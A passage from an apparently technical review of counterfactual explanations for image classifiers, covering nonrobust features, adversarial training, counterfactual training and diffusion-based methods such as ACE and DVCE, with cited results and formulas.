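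*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random version on five sets of medical images. The new classifiers reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 82% on pneumonia (chance is 50%). When the team changed the test images' contrast or added blur, noise or compression, accuracy mostly fell to just above chance, though the pneumonia classifier remained fairly accurate. The patterns therefore carry real information, but much of it depends on the conditions in which the images were made. The test used artificial distortions and images only 32 pixels wide, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would drop between two hospitals.

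Buckner asks whether such patterns belong to the objects in the pictures. They might be more like lens flares, which can help with prediction even though the camera produces them.

### When the noise is accurate and the clean picture misleads

A simplified version of a case that Ilyas and colleagues analysed mathematically shows what this means for explanations. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs using two independent, normally distributed measurements. People can see *shape*, which averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. They cannot see *grain*, which averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Grain differs less between the animals but predicts the label far more reliably. The most accurate weighted sum divides each measurement's average for cats by its variance to get the weight:

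$$\text{score} = \text{shape} + 1000 \times \text{grain}$$

A positive score means "cat", and a typical cat scores 1 + 100 = 101. The smallest L2 change that moves this cat to the decision boundary lowers grain by 0.101 and shape by only 0.0001. A viewer sees no difference, but the change correctly shows that the decision depended almost entirely on grain.

Suppose that an explanation method returns a typical dog instead. Shape falls from 1 to −1, grain falls from 0.1 to −0.1, and the score falls from 101 to −101. The viewer sees only the new shape and concludes that it changed the decision, although shape accounts for just 2 of the 202 points by which the score fell.

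The scaled L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended would not help, because grain still moves the score far more per unit of variation. Their other objection does apply, because the altered cat has a grain of about zero, ten standard deviations from the average for either animal, and no real photograph looks like that. But an unrealistic input can still show accurately what a score depends on.

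Ilyas and colleagues concluded that, as long as models rely on such patterns, nobody can expect explanations to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They warned that methods designed to make explanations look sensible hide patterns the model uses. This conflict is greatest when patterns people cannot see almost entirely determine the output, as in the example. Real image classifiers also use visible patterns, so a clean picture may be only partly misleading, but people cannot tell how misleading it is from the picture alone.

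### Quirks and overlapping concepts

Some noise reveals no predictive pattern. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that Preetum Nakkiran had made adversarial examples from which a new classifier could not learn to recognise ordinary images. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) investigated how common such examples are. They trained four more copies of a classifier from different random starting points, then checked whether images altered to fool the original also changed the copies' average output. If the output hardly changed, they concluded that the attack had exploited a quirk of the original's weights.

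On CIFAR-10, some successful attacks shifted the copies' output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between real images of the two classes. These made up 64% of successful attacks when no pixel value could change by more than 1/255, 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

Requiring a counterfactual to be the closest input with a different output can be unhelpful, because the closest ones are the most likely to be quirks of one classifier. A quirk accurately shows where that classifier's boundary lies, but it shows little about what the classifier learned from its data. A slightly larger change is often more informative.

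Crawford and colleagues also found that random edits can help reveal images designed to fool only one classifier. When they randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured altered images, as they had done with the training images, 86% of these images went back to their original label, whereas ordinary PGD images kept the attacker's chosen label 95% of the time.

Another proposed cause is the way a network stores concepts internally. It can represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one concept then slightly activates others. If 1,000 unrelated concepts each overlap with "dog" by 0.01, raising each by 0.1 raises "dog" by 1, much as thousands of tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the score.

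In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built small networks in which they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps between features. The changes that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score about 0. The researchers present superposition as one sufficient cause of adversarial vulnerability among several.

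Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. It would explain why the changes look like noise, since they activate many unrelated concepts. It might also explain the relabelling experiment, if the noise contains traces of concepts that the network uses. Their evidence from a full-size image classifier is indirect, because they could not vary the amount of superposition in it and observe the effect.

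If they are right, the noise accurately reflects the network's computation but is not evidence that the classifier relies on an invisible pattern in the photographs. Translating the noise into the network's own concepts, as Browne and Swift hoped to do, might produce a long list of concepts unrelated to the picture.

### When nobody can read the explanation

The obvious reply to Ilyas and colleagues, which follows from Browne and Swift's position, is that an explanation nobody can understand explains nothing. Buckner similarly notes that explanations based on patterns people cannot grasp are unlikely to produce a feeling of understanding, which some philosophers consider essential to a successful explanation.

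This is a good reason not to hand the noise to a patient or a loan applicant, but it doesn't make a clean picture a more accurate explanation. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies mainly on grain, and a doctor receives a counterfactual X-ray in which a cloudy patch of lung has cleared. The doctor would reasonably conclude that the classifier responds to cloudy patches and might trust it on images from a new scanner, where the grain is different and the classifier may fail. An engineer can learn from the noise without being able to read it. Its size shows how small a change is enough to alter the output, and testing it on separately trained copies of the classifier helps show whether it reflects a pattern in the data or a quirk of one model.

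*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of these patterns are entangled with ones that people recognise, and may be easier to interpret than attacks make them seem. Buckner describes experiments in which people looked at nonsense images and guessed which labels a network had given them. They did better than chance for most of the images.

If a classifier relies on patterns that people cannot see, a readable explanation has to leave those patterns out. Ilyas and colleagues therefore don't expect better explanation methods alone to solve the problem. They argue that developers have to change how they train the classifier.

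## Training the classifier so that its counterfactuals are meaningful

Adversarial training began as a defence against attacks. Developers attack each training example and teach the classifier to label the attacked version correctly. Researchers then noticed that this training also helps with explanation. A plain attack on the resulting classifier draws features that people associate with the target class, such as stripes, fur or petals, instead of adding noise to the photograph.

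### Attacking the classifier while it learns

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even when an attacker picks the worst change δ from a set *S* of allowed changes:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker maximises the loss and the developer minimises what the attacker achieves, so this is called a min-max problem. Training alternates between the two:

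1. Take a small batch of training examples with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each example to find a change that raises the loss.
3. Hold the attacked examples fixed, keep their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them.
4. Attack the next batch using the updated weights.

In the earlier example of cats and dogs, the classifier used two measurements: visible shape, which averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and invisible grain, which averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs. Suppose an attacker can shift each measurement by up to 0.2. That is enough to give a typical cat the grain of a typical dog, so any weight on grain helps the attacker more than it helps the classifier. The best weighted sum under attack therefore uses only shape.

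| Score | Accuracy on unaltered animals | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| shape + 1000 × grain | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| shape | 84% | 79% |

A search has to lower shape by 1 to bring a typical cat to the new classifier's decision boundary, and a viewer can see that change. The explanation is now both readable and faithful, but the classifier's accuracy has dropped by 16 points because it no longer uses its best evidence.

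The change needed is also five times the attacker's limit. Counterfactual searches on robust classifiers likewise allow much larger changes than the attacks used in training.

### One classifier as a drawing tool

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used targeted PGD on a robust classifier to generate recognisable images of animals and objects. They drew a blurry random starting image from a normal distribution fitted to pictures of one class, then used PGD to raise that class's score. With classifiers trained on pairs of categories, the same method turned horses into zebras, apples into oranges and summer scenes into winter ones.

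The robust ImageNet classifier that generated these images classified only 45% of photographs correctly. Its images were less realistic than those of BigGAN, a leading generator at the time, by a standard measure that compares generated images with real ones (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). It scored better than BigGAN on another measure, which rewards images that a separate network classifies confidently. Santurkar and colleagues attributed this to their images being essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too. A second network's confidence is therefore weak evidence that a counterfactual looks right.

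When one of their robust classifiers was used to turn images of horses into zebras, the background changed instead of the animal. This is a failure for image editing, but it is useful for explaining the classifier because it suggests that the classifier distinguished horses from zebras partly by their surroundings.

*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) turned the attack into an explanation method. Its counterfactual is the image within a fixed L2 distance of the original that the classifier assigns to the target class with the highest confidence. On a conventionally trained classifier, the search immediately reached very high confidence but added only noise to the image.

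"Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability" reports that adversarial training leaves classifiers too confident about images that belong to none of their classes. A search for a counterfactual can then reach high confidence before any feature of the target class has appeared. The paper's training method, RATIO, also attacks unrelated images and teaches the classifier to spread its confidence on these images evenly over all classes. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, the average confidence in the top class on unrelated images was 56% after adversarial training and 32% after RATIO.

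### Searching inside a fixed ball

L2 distance has a drawback on larger photographs, because the search spreads changes across the whole picture, including the background. L1 distance has the opposite problem and turns a few single pixels extreme colours. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, chose a compromise, the L1.5 distance, which raises the size of each change to the power 1.5, adds up the results and takes the sum to the power 2/3. Their method solves

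$$\max_{x'}\; \log p(t \mid x') \quad\text{such that}\quad \|x'-x\|_{1.5}\le \epsilon$$

where *p*(*t* | *x′*) is the classifier's confidence in target class *t*, and every pixel must stay in its valid range. The allowed images form a ball around the original. Boreiko and colleagues preferred a fixed ball to the weight λ because a distance limit is easier to interpret.

PGD needs a quick way to return to the ball of allowed images after each step, and none exists for L1.5 distance. An adapted version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm avoids this problem. At each step it treats the log-confidence as a weighted sum of the pixels, finds the allowed image that would maximise this sum, and moves part of the way towards it. Any point between two allowed images is also allowed, so the algorithm never leaves the ball.

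The search looks for the image in the ball with the highest classifier confidence in the target class. This image may lie well past the decision boundary, so it isn't the smallest change that alters the decision. If the ball is too small, it may contain no valid counterfactual. Boreiko and colleagues suggested letting users vary the radius and watch the changes grow.

They asked 18 machine-learning researchers to judge counterfactuals for 94 images:

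| Distance | Realistic | Meaningful features of the target class | Subtle but understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| L1.5 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| L2 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

The L1.5 images did best on realism and subtlety, but participants still judged most of them unrealistic. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) later named artefacts as a weakness of the approach. All the realism has to come from the classifier, which was not trained to generate images.

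### Which classifier the picture explains

A more serious objection is that these counterfactuals explain only the robust classifier. Suppose a hospital already uses a conventionally trained classifier, and a researcher trains a robust version to get readable pictures. Adversarial training stops the new classifier from using the invisible patterns on which the hospital's classifier may rely most. In the example of cats and dogs, the robust classifier's counterfactual changes shape, which accounts for about 1% of the original classifier's score for a typical cat. The picture would therefore be misleading about the classifier in use, even though it is faithful to the new one. A robust classifier can help guide the search for another classifier's counterfactuals, as Augustin, Boreiko and their co-authors proposed, but this requires additional techniques.

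The two classifiers are more likely to share a shortcut if it is visible. When Boreiko and colleagues used the robust classifier to generate counterfactuals for the class "Granny Smith", something like text kept appearing in the images. They found watermarks in 90 of the 1,300 training photographs of these apples, 53 of them from the same stock-photo agency. They added that agency's watermark to the test images and measured precision, the share of images classified as "Granny Smith" that really showed one.

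| Classifier | Overall accuracy, no watermark | Precision, no watermark | Precision, with watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% | 61.1% | 43.8% |
| Conventional ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 90.3% | 53.2% |
| Larger conventional network | 86.6% | 90.3% | 68.3% |

The conventional classifiers, including one trained on a much larger private image collection, had the same weakness. The counterfactual alone could not have established this, but it suggested a test that anyone could run on the classifier they use.

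The counterfactuals also exposed a shortcut the classifier used for white sharks. Starting from an image of a coral reef, the search produced a shark when the target class was tiger shark, but a grid when it was white shark. Many training photographs of white sharks contain parts of the cage that protects the photographer. A method that allowed only realistic sharks might have hidden this shortcut.

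### Why robust gradients become meaningful

The effect also occurs in classifiers trained without adversarial attacks. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) found it in classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the input. Any explanation of the effect therefore has to apply to robust classifiers in general.

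Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proposed one and tested it. They start from the idea that real images lie on a thin surface within the space of all pixel combinations. Small random noise has a part that runs along this surface, towards other realistic images, and a part at right angles that leads away from them. The gradient *g* of a score splits the same way, into *g*<sub>on</sub> and *g*<sub>off</sub>. For small noise, the score changes by the product of gradient and noise, so

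$$\frac{\text{average squared change from off-surface noise}}{\text{average squared change from all noise}} \;\approx\; \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

If off-surface noise hardly affects a classifier, the left side is close to zero, so the gradient must run almost entirely along the surface. A search that follows the gradient will at first turn the image into another realistic one.

Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but the classifier only needs sensitivity along the surface to tell real images apart, so training can remove off-surface sensitivity without hurting accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training. As they strengthened the training, sensitivity to off-surface noise fell first while sensitivity along the surface stayed roughly constant. Past a certain point, sensitivity along the surface also fell,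 and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

They also compared the classifiers' gradients with the direction in which a diffusion model (an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step) would change an image to make it more typical of its class. The gradients looked most like this direction when the classifiers were moderately robust. Weakly robust classifiers had noisy gradients, and excessively robust ones had poor gradients and poor accuracy.

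A gradient could point towards a more realistic background, so realism alone does not make it useful. In a further test, the team added a letter "A", unrelated to the label, to images of handwritten digits. Noise on the letter affected an ordinary classifier less than noise on the digit did, and the difference was much larger for a robust classifier. This supports their view that a robust classifier's gradients concentrate on the parts of an image that predict its label. However, they have not proved that robust training must have this effect, and the diffusion model is only a stand-in for the ideal classifier's gradients.

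Other work reaches compatible results from different starting points. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) and *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) describe a classifier as assigning each image an energy, which is low for images it treats as typical. The second paper reports that attacks usually push images into high-energy regions, and that adversarial training returns the attacked images to low energy, close to real data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes adversarial examples to the enormous number of directions in which an image can vary while a network still recognises a given concept in it. It predicted that more robust networks would have fewer such directions, and its tests confirmed this.

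### The cost in accuracy

Developers will hesitate to replace a good classifier with a worse one to get better explanations. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured the loss for 186 robust classifiers from a public leaderboard. The fairest of these comparisons uses only robust classifiers for which a conventional accuracy is available for exactly the same architecture:

| Data set and largest training attack | Classifiers compared | Average change in accuracy |
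|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity of 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity of 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points |

The average loss ranged from 7.7 to 29.5 points relative to the best conventional classifier of any design. All these gaps are between published results, so they also reflect differences in training recipes and data.

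The leaderboard ranks classifiers by how well they resist attacks, but explanations seem to need less robustness than security does. Boreiko and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against L2 attacks with different size limits. A limit of 0.1 was too small to give good counterfactuals, limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 gave similar ones, and a limit of 1 produced more artefacts. Augustin, Meinke and Hein found that a limit of 0.25 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.2% to 94.0%, whereas 0.5 reduced it to 90.8%. On CIFAR-100, even the smaller limit reduced accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. *MAGIC* (2022) applies the same approach to image synthesis, using a mildly robust classifier that stays accurate enough for ordinary use.

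Stronger training attacks can also add very little robustness. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), a method that raised the attack's limit partway through training lost 4.5 points of accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and gained only 0.2 points under a standard set of attacks.

Better training methods can reduce the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) fine-tuned two accurate models that recognise where a photograph was taken. Their accuracy on unaltered images fell by 4.6 and 4.7 points, and they then found the right place for 47% and 55% of attacked images. Plain adversarial training did better under attack only when it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 14.3 and 13.0 points. The experiment did not involve counterfactuals, so it is unclear whether the new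 method also produces readable ones.

Adversarial training can reduce privacy as well as accuracy. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studied attacks that reconstruct training data from a model and found that they recover more from robust models. The gradients of adversarially trained face-recognition models traced eyes, noses and mouths. A hospital that makes its classifier's gradients interpretable could therefore also make its patients' images easier to recover.

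### Searching several classifiers at once

*Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Schut, Key and colleagues, 2021) combines adversarial training with an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. The networks' predictions tend to differ on inputs far from the training data, so an input that they all assign to the same class with high probability is more likely to be realistic. For an input between two classes, each network splits its probability between them. A counterfactual with a very high average probability for the target class is therefore likely to be both realistic and unambiguous, so the search needs no separate term for realism and no image generator.

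The search adapts an existing attack that changes one feature at a time:

1. It computes the gradient of the average loss for the target class across the ensemble.
2. It picks the feature with the largest gradient and moves it by a fixed amount in the helpful direction.
3. It repeats this until the target class's average probability passes a threshold, skipping any feature that it has already changed a set number of times.

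Features that a person cannot change stay fixed. To measure realism, Schut and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the target class and another on the original class. They then divided the first autoencoder's error in reconstructing the counterfactual by the second's. A lower ratio means that the counterfactual looks more like the target class.

| Data | Realism ratio, original attack | Realism ratio, ensemble method | L1 distance, original attack | L1 distance, ensemble method |
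|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.11 | 0.98 | 14.4 | 38.3 |
| Breast-cancer cell samples | 1.06 | 0.89 | 1.23 | 2.57 |
| Boston house prices | 1.50 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 1.47 |

The counterfactuals were more realistic on all three data sets, but they were two to three times as far from the originals. On the digits, adding networks helped until there were about ten, and made little difference after that. Adversarial training improved realism further but made the changes less sparse. The altered digits had uneven strokes because the search changes individual pixels.

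An ensemble should also help with the quirks that Crawford and colleagues found, since a change that exploits one network's weights may have little effect on the others, but developers have to train and run several networks. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* develops the idea by treating the two kinds of doubt separately. Its search avoids unfamiliar inputs from the start and moves away from borderline cases only after crossing the decision boundary.

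### Counterfactual training

Adversarial training improves counterfactuals only as a side effect. *Counterfactual Training*, by Altmeyer and colleagues, makes them part of the training objective. In each round, the method samples some training examples, picks a random target class for each and runs a counterfactual search on the current classifier. It uses the search twice. The last unfinished counterfactual in which no feature has changed by more than a small limit serves as an adversarial example, *x*<sub>adv</sub>. If the search reaches the target class, the finished counterfactual *x′* is paired with a real example *x*⁺ of that class. The classifier then learns by minimising a loss with four terms:

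$$L(\theta,x,y)\;+\;\lambda_1\big[Z_t(x')-Z_t(x^+)\big]\;+\;\lambda_2\,L(\theta,x_{\text{adv}},y_{\text{adv}})\;+\;\lambda_3\big[Z_t(x')^2+Z_t(x^+)^2\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on training data. The second lowers the counterfactual's target-class score and raises the real example's, so a later search has to get closer to real examples to succeed. As the counterfactuals start to resemble real data, the two effects cancel out. The third term trains the classifier to give the adversarial example its original label, *y*<sub>adv</sub>, as in adversarial training. The last keeps the scores from growing without limit. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) had already pointed out that adversarial training resembles the kind of training the second term comes from, since both generate examples that strongly activate the model and then weaken its response to them.

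Suppose the classifier uses a weighted sum of income and age to decide on loans. If real successful applicants earn more than the counterfactual applicant, the second term increases the weight on income. If they are older, it would also increase the weight on age. To prevent the increase for age, the method sets the real example's age equal to the counterfactual's before computing the term. The classifier then depends less on age relative to income, and an applicant who cannot change their age needs a smaller change in income. Altmeyer and colleagues proved that this adjustment lowers a linear classifier's relative sensitivity to the protected feature, under restrictive assumptions about the data. If a feature can change in only one direction, the method ignores a difference only when closing it would require a change in the other direction.

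They compared the method with conventional training of the same small neural network on nine data sets. The table shows the percentage change in two measures of implausibility and in the L1 distance to a valid counterfactual when some features cannot change. Negative numbers are improvements, and brackets mark changes that were not statistically significant at the 1% level.

| Data | Average distance from real examples | Difference between the two distributions | Cost with protected features |
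|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters (synthetic) | −26 | −51 | −16 |
| Circles (synthetic) | −59 | −94 | −43 |
| Moons (synthetic) | −20 | (−8) | −5 |
| Overlapping clusters (synthetic) | (+2) | (+28) | −41 |
| Adult | (0) | −34 | (−4) |
| California housing | −11 | −63 | −44 |
| Credit-card default | −10 | −50 | +18 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11 | −25 | −66 |
| Handwritten digits | −6 | (+70) | +35 |

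The reduction in implausibility of up to 90% that the paper highlights comes from the synthetic circles dataset. On the real tabular datasets, counterfactuals were at most 11% closer to real examples on average, although the measure that compares whole distributions improved more. The distance between an input and its counterfactual fell by 19% on average, according to the paper's introduction, but it rose for credit-card default and handwritten digits. Altmeyer and colleagues think the extra distance needed for plausibility outweighed the benefit of protecting features in these two cases.

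The size of the change needed to reach a counterfactual fell most on Give Me Some Credit, but this reduction is also hard to attribute to feature protection. A separate measure of the classifier's sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on that data set, while it fell on the other eight. Something else in the training probably made the required changes smaller.

On some datasets, the search also failed more often after counterfactual training. The share of cases in which it reached the target class fell from 99% with the conventional classifier to 68% on Adult, and from 100% to 72% on credit-card default. The table covers only valid counterfactuals, so its averages exclude people for whom the search found none. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches can find more counterfactuals and that a valid one may still require too much of the applicant. Both points are fair, but a bank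 would need to know how many applicants would get no advice within a realistic search time.

Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same on most data sets and fell substantially only on Give Me Some Credit. Resistance to attacks improved on all the real data sets. When the team removed one term at a time, the comparison with real examples contributed most to plausibility. The adversarial term also helped on Adult and the digits.

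They acknowledge several limits:

- Training takes longer, and the results depend heavily on the settings and on the method that generates the counterfactuals. The best was ECCCo, which is designed for faithfulness.
- Protecting age does not protect against other features that reveal it.
- A lender could misuse the method to favour features that some groups find harder to change, such as education.
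- The method applies only to classification.

Training with counterfactuals does not by itself make them plausible. In *Generalizability through Explainability*, Giorgi, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) also put counterfactuals in the loss, but only to keep training examples away from the decision boundary and so reduce overfitting. They deliberately ignored whether the counterfactuals were realistic.

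### Whether to blame the classifier or the explanation

Altmeyer and colleagues justify this retraining by arguing that developers should treat implausible counterfactuals as faults in the model, instead of designing explanation methods that avoid them. A method can always search for a plausible counterfactual, even when the classifier would accept countless absurd ones, and the person who receives it would never learn about the absurd ones. Similarly, when the image search used by Boreiko and colleagues draws a cage instead of a shark, they consider this "not a failure" of the explanation, because it shows that the classifier is imperfect.

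Developers who are still building a classifier have a strong reason to retrain it when a search that uses only the classifier returns nonsense. Retraining may remove the fault, while hiding the nonsense leaves it in place. This reason is weaker when the nonsense comes from the search. For example, L1 distance produced extreme colours on a classifier that gave better pictures under L1.5. Developers should therefore try more than one distance before concluding that the classifier is at fault.

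Training a classifier this way also does little for someone whom an existing classifier has already refused. Altmeyer and colleagues found that their method still helps when it begins halfway through training, and they suggest using it to fine-tune conventionally trained classifiers. A bank could then avoid training a new classifier from scratch, but the fine-tuned classifier may weigh income, debt and age differently from the original. Its counterfactuals could guide future applicants, but an explanation of the earlier refusal would still have to come from the original classifier.

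## Filtering the attack through an image generator

A hospital that wants to explain its existing classifier's decisions has to search for counterfactuals using that classifier, even if the classifier is not robust and a plain attack on it produces only noise. Since 2022, researchers have addressed this by combining the search with a diffusion model. They leave the classifier's weights unchanged and use the diffusion model to remove changes that do not look like part of a real image.

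### How diffusion models edit an image

A diffusion model learns to undo the addition of noise. During training, developers mix each image *x* with random noise *z* from a normal distribution:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,z$$

The number *a<sub>t</sub>* falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level *t* rises, so the image gradually disappears. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in *x<sub>t</sub>*, and subtracting part of this estimate gives a slightly cleaner image. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and repeats this step many times. To edit an existing image, a user adds a moderate amount of noise and lets the model remove it. The noise destroys fine detail but leaves the overall layout, and the model fills in detail typical of its training images.

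*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) was the first paper to use a diffusion model to generate counterfactuals. Its method, DiME, adds noise to the image up to level 60 of 200, then removes it step by step. At each step it also shifts the image to make the target class more likely, while penalising differences from the original.

The classifier's gradient gives this direction, but a classifier trained on clean images is unreliable on noisy ones. DiME therefore produces a clean copy of the image at every step and applies the classifier to the copy. A copy made at level 60 takes 60 denoising steps, one made at level 59 takes 59, and so on, for a total of about 1,800 steps per explanation. If the result does not reach the target class, DiME starts again with a larger weight on the classifier, up to three times in all.

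### ACE: an attack through the filter

The same team's next paper, *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, goes back to an ordinary attack and uses the diffusion model as a filter in front of the classifier. The method, ACE, solves

$$\min_{x'}\; L\big(F_\tau(x'),\,y'\big) + \lambda_d\, d(x', x)$$

Here *F*<sub>τ</sub> is the filter, which adds noise up to level τ and removes it again, *L* is the classifier's loss for the target class *y′*, and *d* is the L1 or L2 distance from the original. The search starts from the original image and repeats five operations:

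1. It adds noise to the current image up to level τ.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise in τ steps.
3. The classifier processes the filtered image, and its loss for the target class is added to the distance penalty.
4. The search computes the gradient of this total with respect to the current image, working back through the classifier and all τ denoising steps.
5. PGD uses the gradient to update the current image, with no limit on the total change.

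The filter removes most of the faint noise that would otherwise fool the classifier. A change lowers the loss only if it survives denoising, and changes that survive tend to look like parts of real images, such as a raised corner of the mouth. Together, the filter and the classifier behave like a robust classifier, even though the classifier has not been retrained.

A τ that adds too little noise would let adversarial changes through, and one that adds too much would alter the image before the attack had changed anything. The team chose a τ at which the filtered image still looked like the original and received the same label. For CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, τ was 5 steps out of 50.

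ACE used 50 PGD updates per image. Plain gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack also produced meaningful changes but needed twice as many updates. Each explanation took about 500 passes through the diffusion model, which made ACE 3.6 times as fast as DiME.

The filter can still change things that don't matter to the decision, such as a person's hair. A second stage therefore limits the changes to part of the image:

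1. ACE measures how much each pixel has changed, adding up its three colours, and divides by the largest change in the image.
2. It spreads each change over a square of 15 by 15 pixels and keeps the areas where the result exceeds a threshold, usually 0.15. These areas form the mask.
3. It adds noise to the altered image again and removes it step by step. At every step, it replaces everything outside the mask with the original image at the same noise level.

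The final picture differs from the original only inside the mask. The mask also shows a viewer where to look.

### How researchers score image counterfactuals

The comparisons in this literature rely on a few standard measures:

- *Flip rate* is the percentage of counterfactuals that get the target output, so it measures validity.
- *FID*, or Fréchet Inception Distance, measures realism. A separate network turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the averages and variation of these features between two collections of images. Lower is better.
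- *Face similarity* compares a face with its counterfactual. A face-recognition network encodes both, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two codes, so higher is better. For other images, researchers use a general-purpose image network in the same way.
- *COUT* measures how strongly the classifier's output shifts from the original class to the target class as the image changes into the counterfactual. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

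In 2023, ACE with L1 distance clearly outperformed DiME at adding or removing smiles on CelebA. Its FID was 1.27 against 3.17, its COUT 0.78 against 0.53 and its face similarity 0.87 against 0.73. ACE's flip rate is less certain, because the ACE paper reports 99.9% but a 2026 comparison lists 97.6%.

FID is biased towards methods like ACE. Most pixels in a counterfactual come from the original photograph, so a method that changes almost nothing gets an excellent score when the comparison set contains the same photographs. The ACE team proposed a correction, sFID, which splits the photographs into two sets, makes counterfactuals from one and compares them with the other. ACE still beats DiME on sFID, but by a smaller margin (3.97 against 4.89).

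None of these numbers measures faithfulness, but the team tested two of ACE's findings on real people. Many counterfactuals that turned "young" into "old" showed a frown, so the team photographed a person before and after frowning, and the classifier's output changed in the same way. Other counterfactuals suggested that high cheekbones and red cheeks made the classifier more likely to predict a smile. The classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence.

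ACE also revealed odd behaviour in a classifier that decides from a street scene whether a car should drive on or slow down. ACE changed the decision by adding the colours of traffic lights to buildings.

### DVCE: borrowing a direction from a robust classifier

Augustin and colleagues wanted a method that could handle ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Their method, DVCE, guides the diffusion process with the classifier's gradient, as DiME does, but avoids making a full clean copy at each step. Rearranging the noise formula gives a one-step estimate of the clean image from the network's estimate of the noise, *ẑ*:

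$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\hat{z}}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

DVCE applies the classifier to *x̂* and then shifts the next image that the diffusion model proposes. If μ is the average of the model's proposals and Σ their variance, the new average is

$$\mu' = \mu + \Sigma\,\|\mu\|\left(C_c\,\frac{g}{\|g\|} - C_d\,\frac{\nabla d}{\|\nabla d\|}\right)$$

The direction *g* leads towards the target class, and ∇*d* is the direction in which the L1 distance from the original grows fastest. Dividing each by its length gives the weights *C<sub>c</sub>* and *C<sub>d</sub>* the same influence on every image, so Augustin and colleagues could keep them at 0.1 and 0.15 throughout. They started halfway through the noising process because an earlier or later start gave a worse balance between realism and closeness.

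If *g* is simply the gradient of a classifier that isn't robust, the picture hardly changes, even though the classifier's output does. The one-step estimate does not filter out adversarial changes well enough. DVCE therefore brings in a second, robust classifier. Let *v* be the gradient of the log-probability of the target class under the classifier being explained, and *w* the same gradient for the robust classifier. All directions within an angle φ of *v* form a cone, and DVCE projects *w* onto it:

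$$g = \begin{cases} w & \text{if the angle between } v \text{ and } w \text{ is at most } \varphi \\ \langle u, w\rangle\, u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$u = \cos\varphi\,\frac{v}{\|v\|} + \sin\varphi\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|}$$

Here *w*<sub>⊥</sub> is the component of *w* perpendicular to *v*, and ⟨*u*, *w*⟩ is the dot product of *u* and *w*. The unit vector *u* lies on the edge of the cone, on the side nearest to *w*.

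Suppose an image had only two pixels, with *v* = (1, 0) and *w* = (0, 2). If φ is 30°, *u* is about (0.87, 0.5), and so is *g*. A small step in this direction raises the explained classifier's log-probability about 87% as much as a step of the same length along *v*. The second component comes from the robust classifier and steers the diffusion model towards visible features.

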